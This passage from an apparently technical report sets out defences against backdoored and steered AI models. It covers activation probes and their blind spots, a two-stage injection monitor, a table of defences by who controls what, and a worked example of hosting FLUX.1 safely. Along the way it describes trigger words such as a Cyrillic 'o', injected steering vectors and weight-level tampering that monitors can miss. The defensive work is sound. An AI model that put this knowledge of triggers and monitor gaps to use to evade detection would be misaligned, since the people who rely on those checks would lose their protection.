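These probes were also designed on the assumption that an attacker controls only the prompt and cannot tamper with the activations they read. If an injection made Claude answer questions about weapons, Anthropic's separate classifier could still help because the harmful text would be visible, but only if the probe first passed the exchange to it. Neither paper reports a test with an injected vector or separate results for requests containing images, although Gemini and Claude both accept images.

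The two-stage design could still help detect injections. A monitor that needs little compute could check every request and send suspicious ones to a slower test, such as a second run without the suspected trigger word. At the layer-to-layer monitor's false-positive rate on Qwen3-VL, these second runs would add only about 2.6% to the total number of runs.

### Who can apply which defence

The available defences depend on which parts of the system an organisation or person controls.

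| Who | What they control | Defences they can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model's publisher | Training and released files | Adversarial training, concept erasure, signing the complete release |
| Company hosting the model | Files, code and activations while the model runs | File and graph checks, vector cleaning, activation monitors, counter-steering, input and output filters |
| Business building on a hosted model | Its own software, the inputs it sends and the answers it receives | Locked dependencies, input cleaning, output filters, regular tests |
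| User with only an interface | Their own requests | Comparing answers with another service, reporting suspicious ones |

A host with open weights can retrain the model if it can afford to. A business that rents access has to ask the host where the model came from, whose code runs it and what the host monitors. The business can also repeat a fixed set of test requests to look for changes in behaviour, but this will miss steering that depends on an unknown trigger.

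Anthropic both publishes and hosts Claude, so it can combine defences that would otherwise require two companies. For Claude Fable 5, it uses classifiers against dangerous cyber requests alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. It set these classifiers to block harmless requests more often than those on its earlier models, in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and businesses that rent the model must accept that trade-off.

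### Example: a company offering an open image generator

A company that downloads FLUX.1 and sells pictures to the public through a website is the host, so it can inspect and change almost everything except how the original developer trained the model.

The company should start by downloading the weights from the original developer, verifying any signature and recording the hash of every file and software package. It should run the weights in a trusted library's implementation, with the publisher's code switched off. If it wants to use someone else's faster version, it should compare that version's computation graph with the trusted one. The LiteLLM attack is also a reason to keep publishing keys and customer passwords off the machines that run the generator, and to block outside connections those machines don't need.

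The company can also clean prompts by replacing look-alike letters in words that mix two alphabets. This would disable Briglia and colleagues' Cyrillic "o" trigger without affecting prompts written entirely in Russian. An attacker could avoid this by using an ordinary word as the trigger, so it is only an easy extra precaution.

The next priority is to check the finished pictures with a filter from a different source than the generator. The company could add an activation correction such as DSS, but should not rely on it alone.

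If the company uses the faster version, it can keep the trusted implementation for investigations. When the filter flags a picture, the company can regenerate it in the trusted implementation with the same prompt and starting noise. If the new picture is ordinary, the company has a reason to suspect the faster version. Small rounding differences can change a picture's details, so the company should check whether the content differs and repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

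The filter will miss some changes, such as a logo that an attacker adds to street scenes. To find such changes, the company could regenerate a random 1% of its pictures in the same way. If the attack affected 100 pictures a day, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, on the first day and about 95% within three days, though somebody would still have to notice the logo. If the attacker had put the change into the weights, both versions would draw the logo, so comparing them wouldn't expose the attack.
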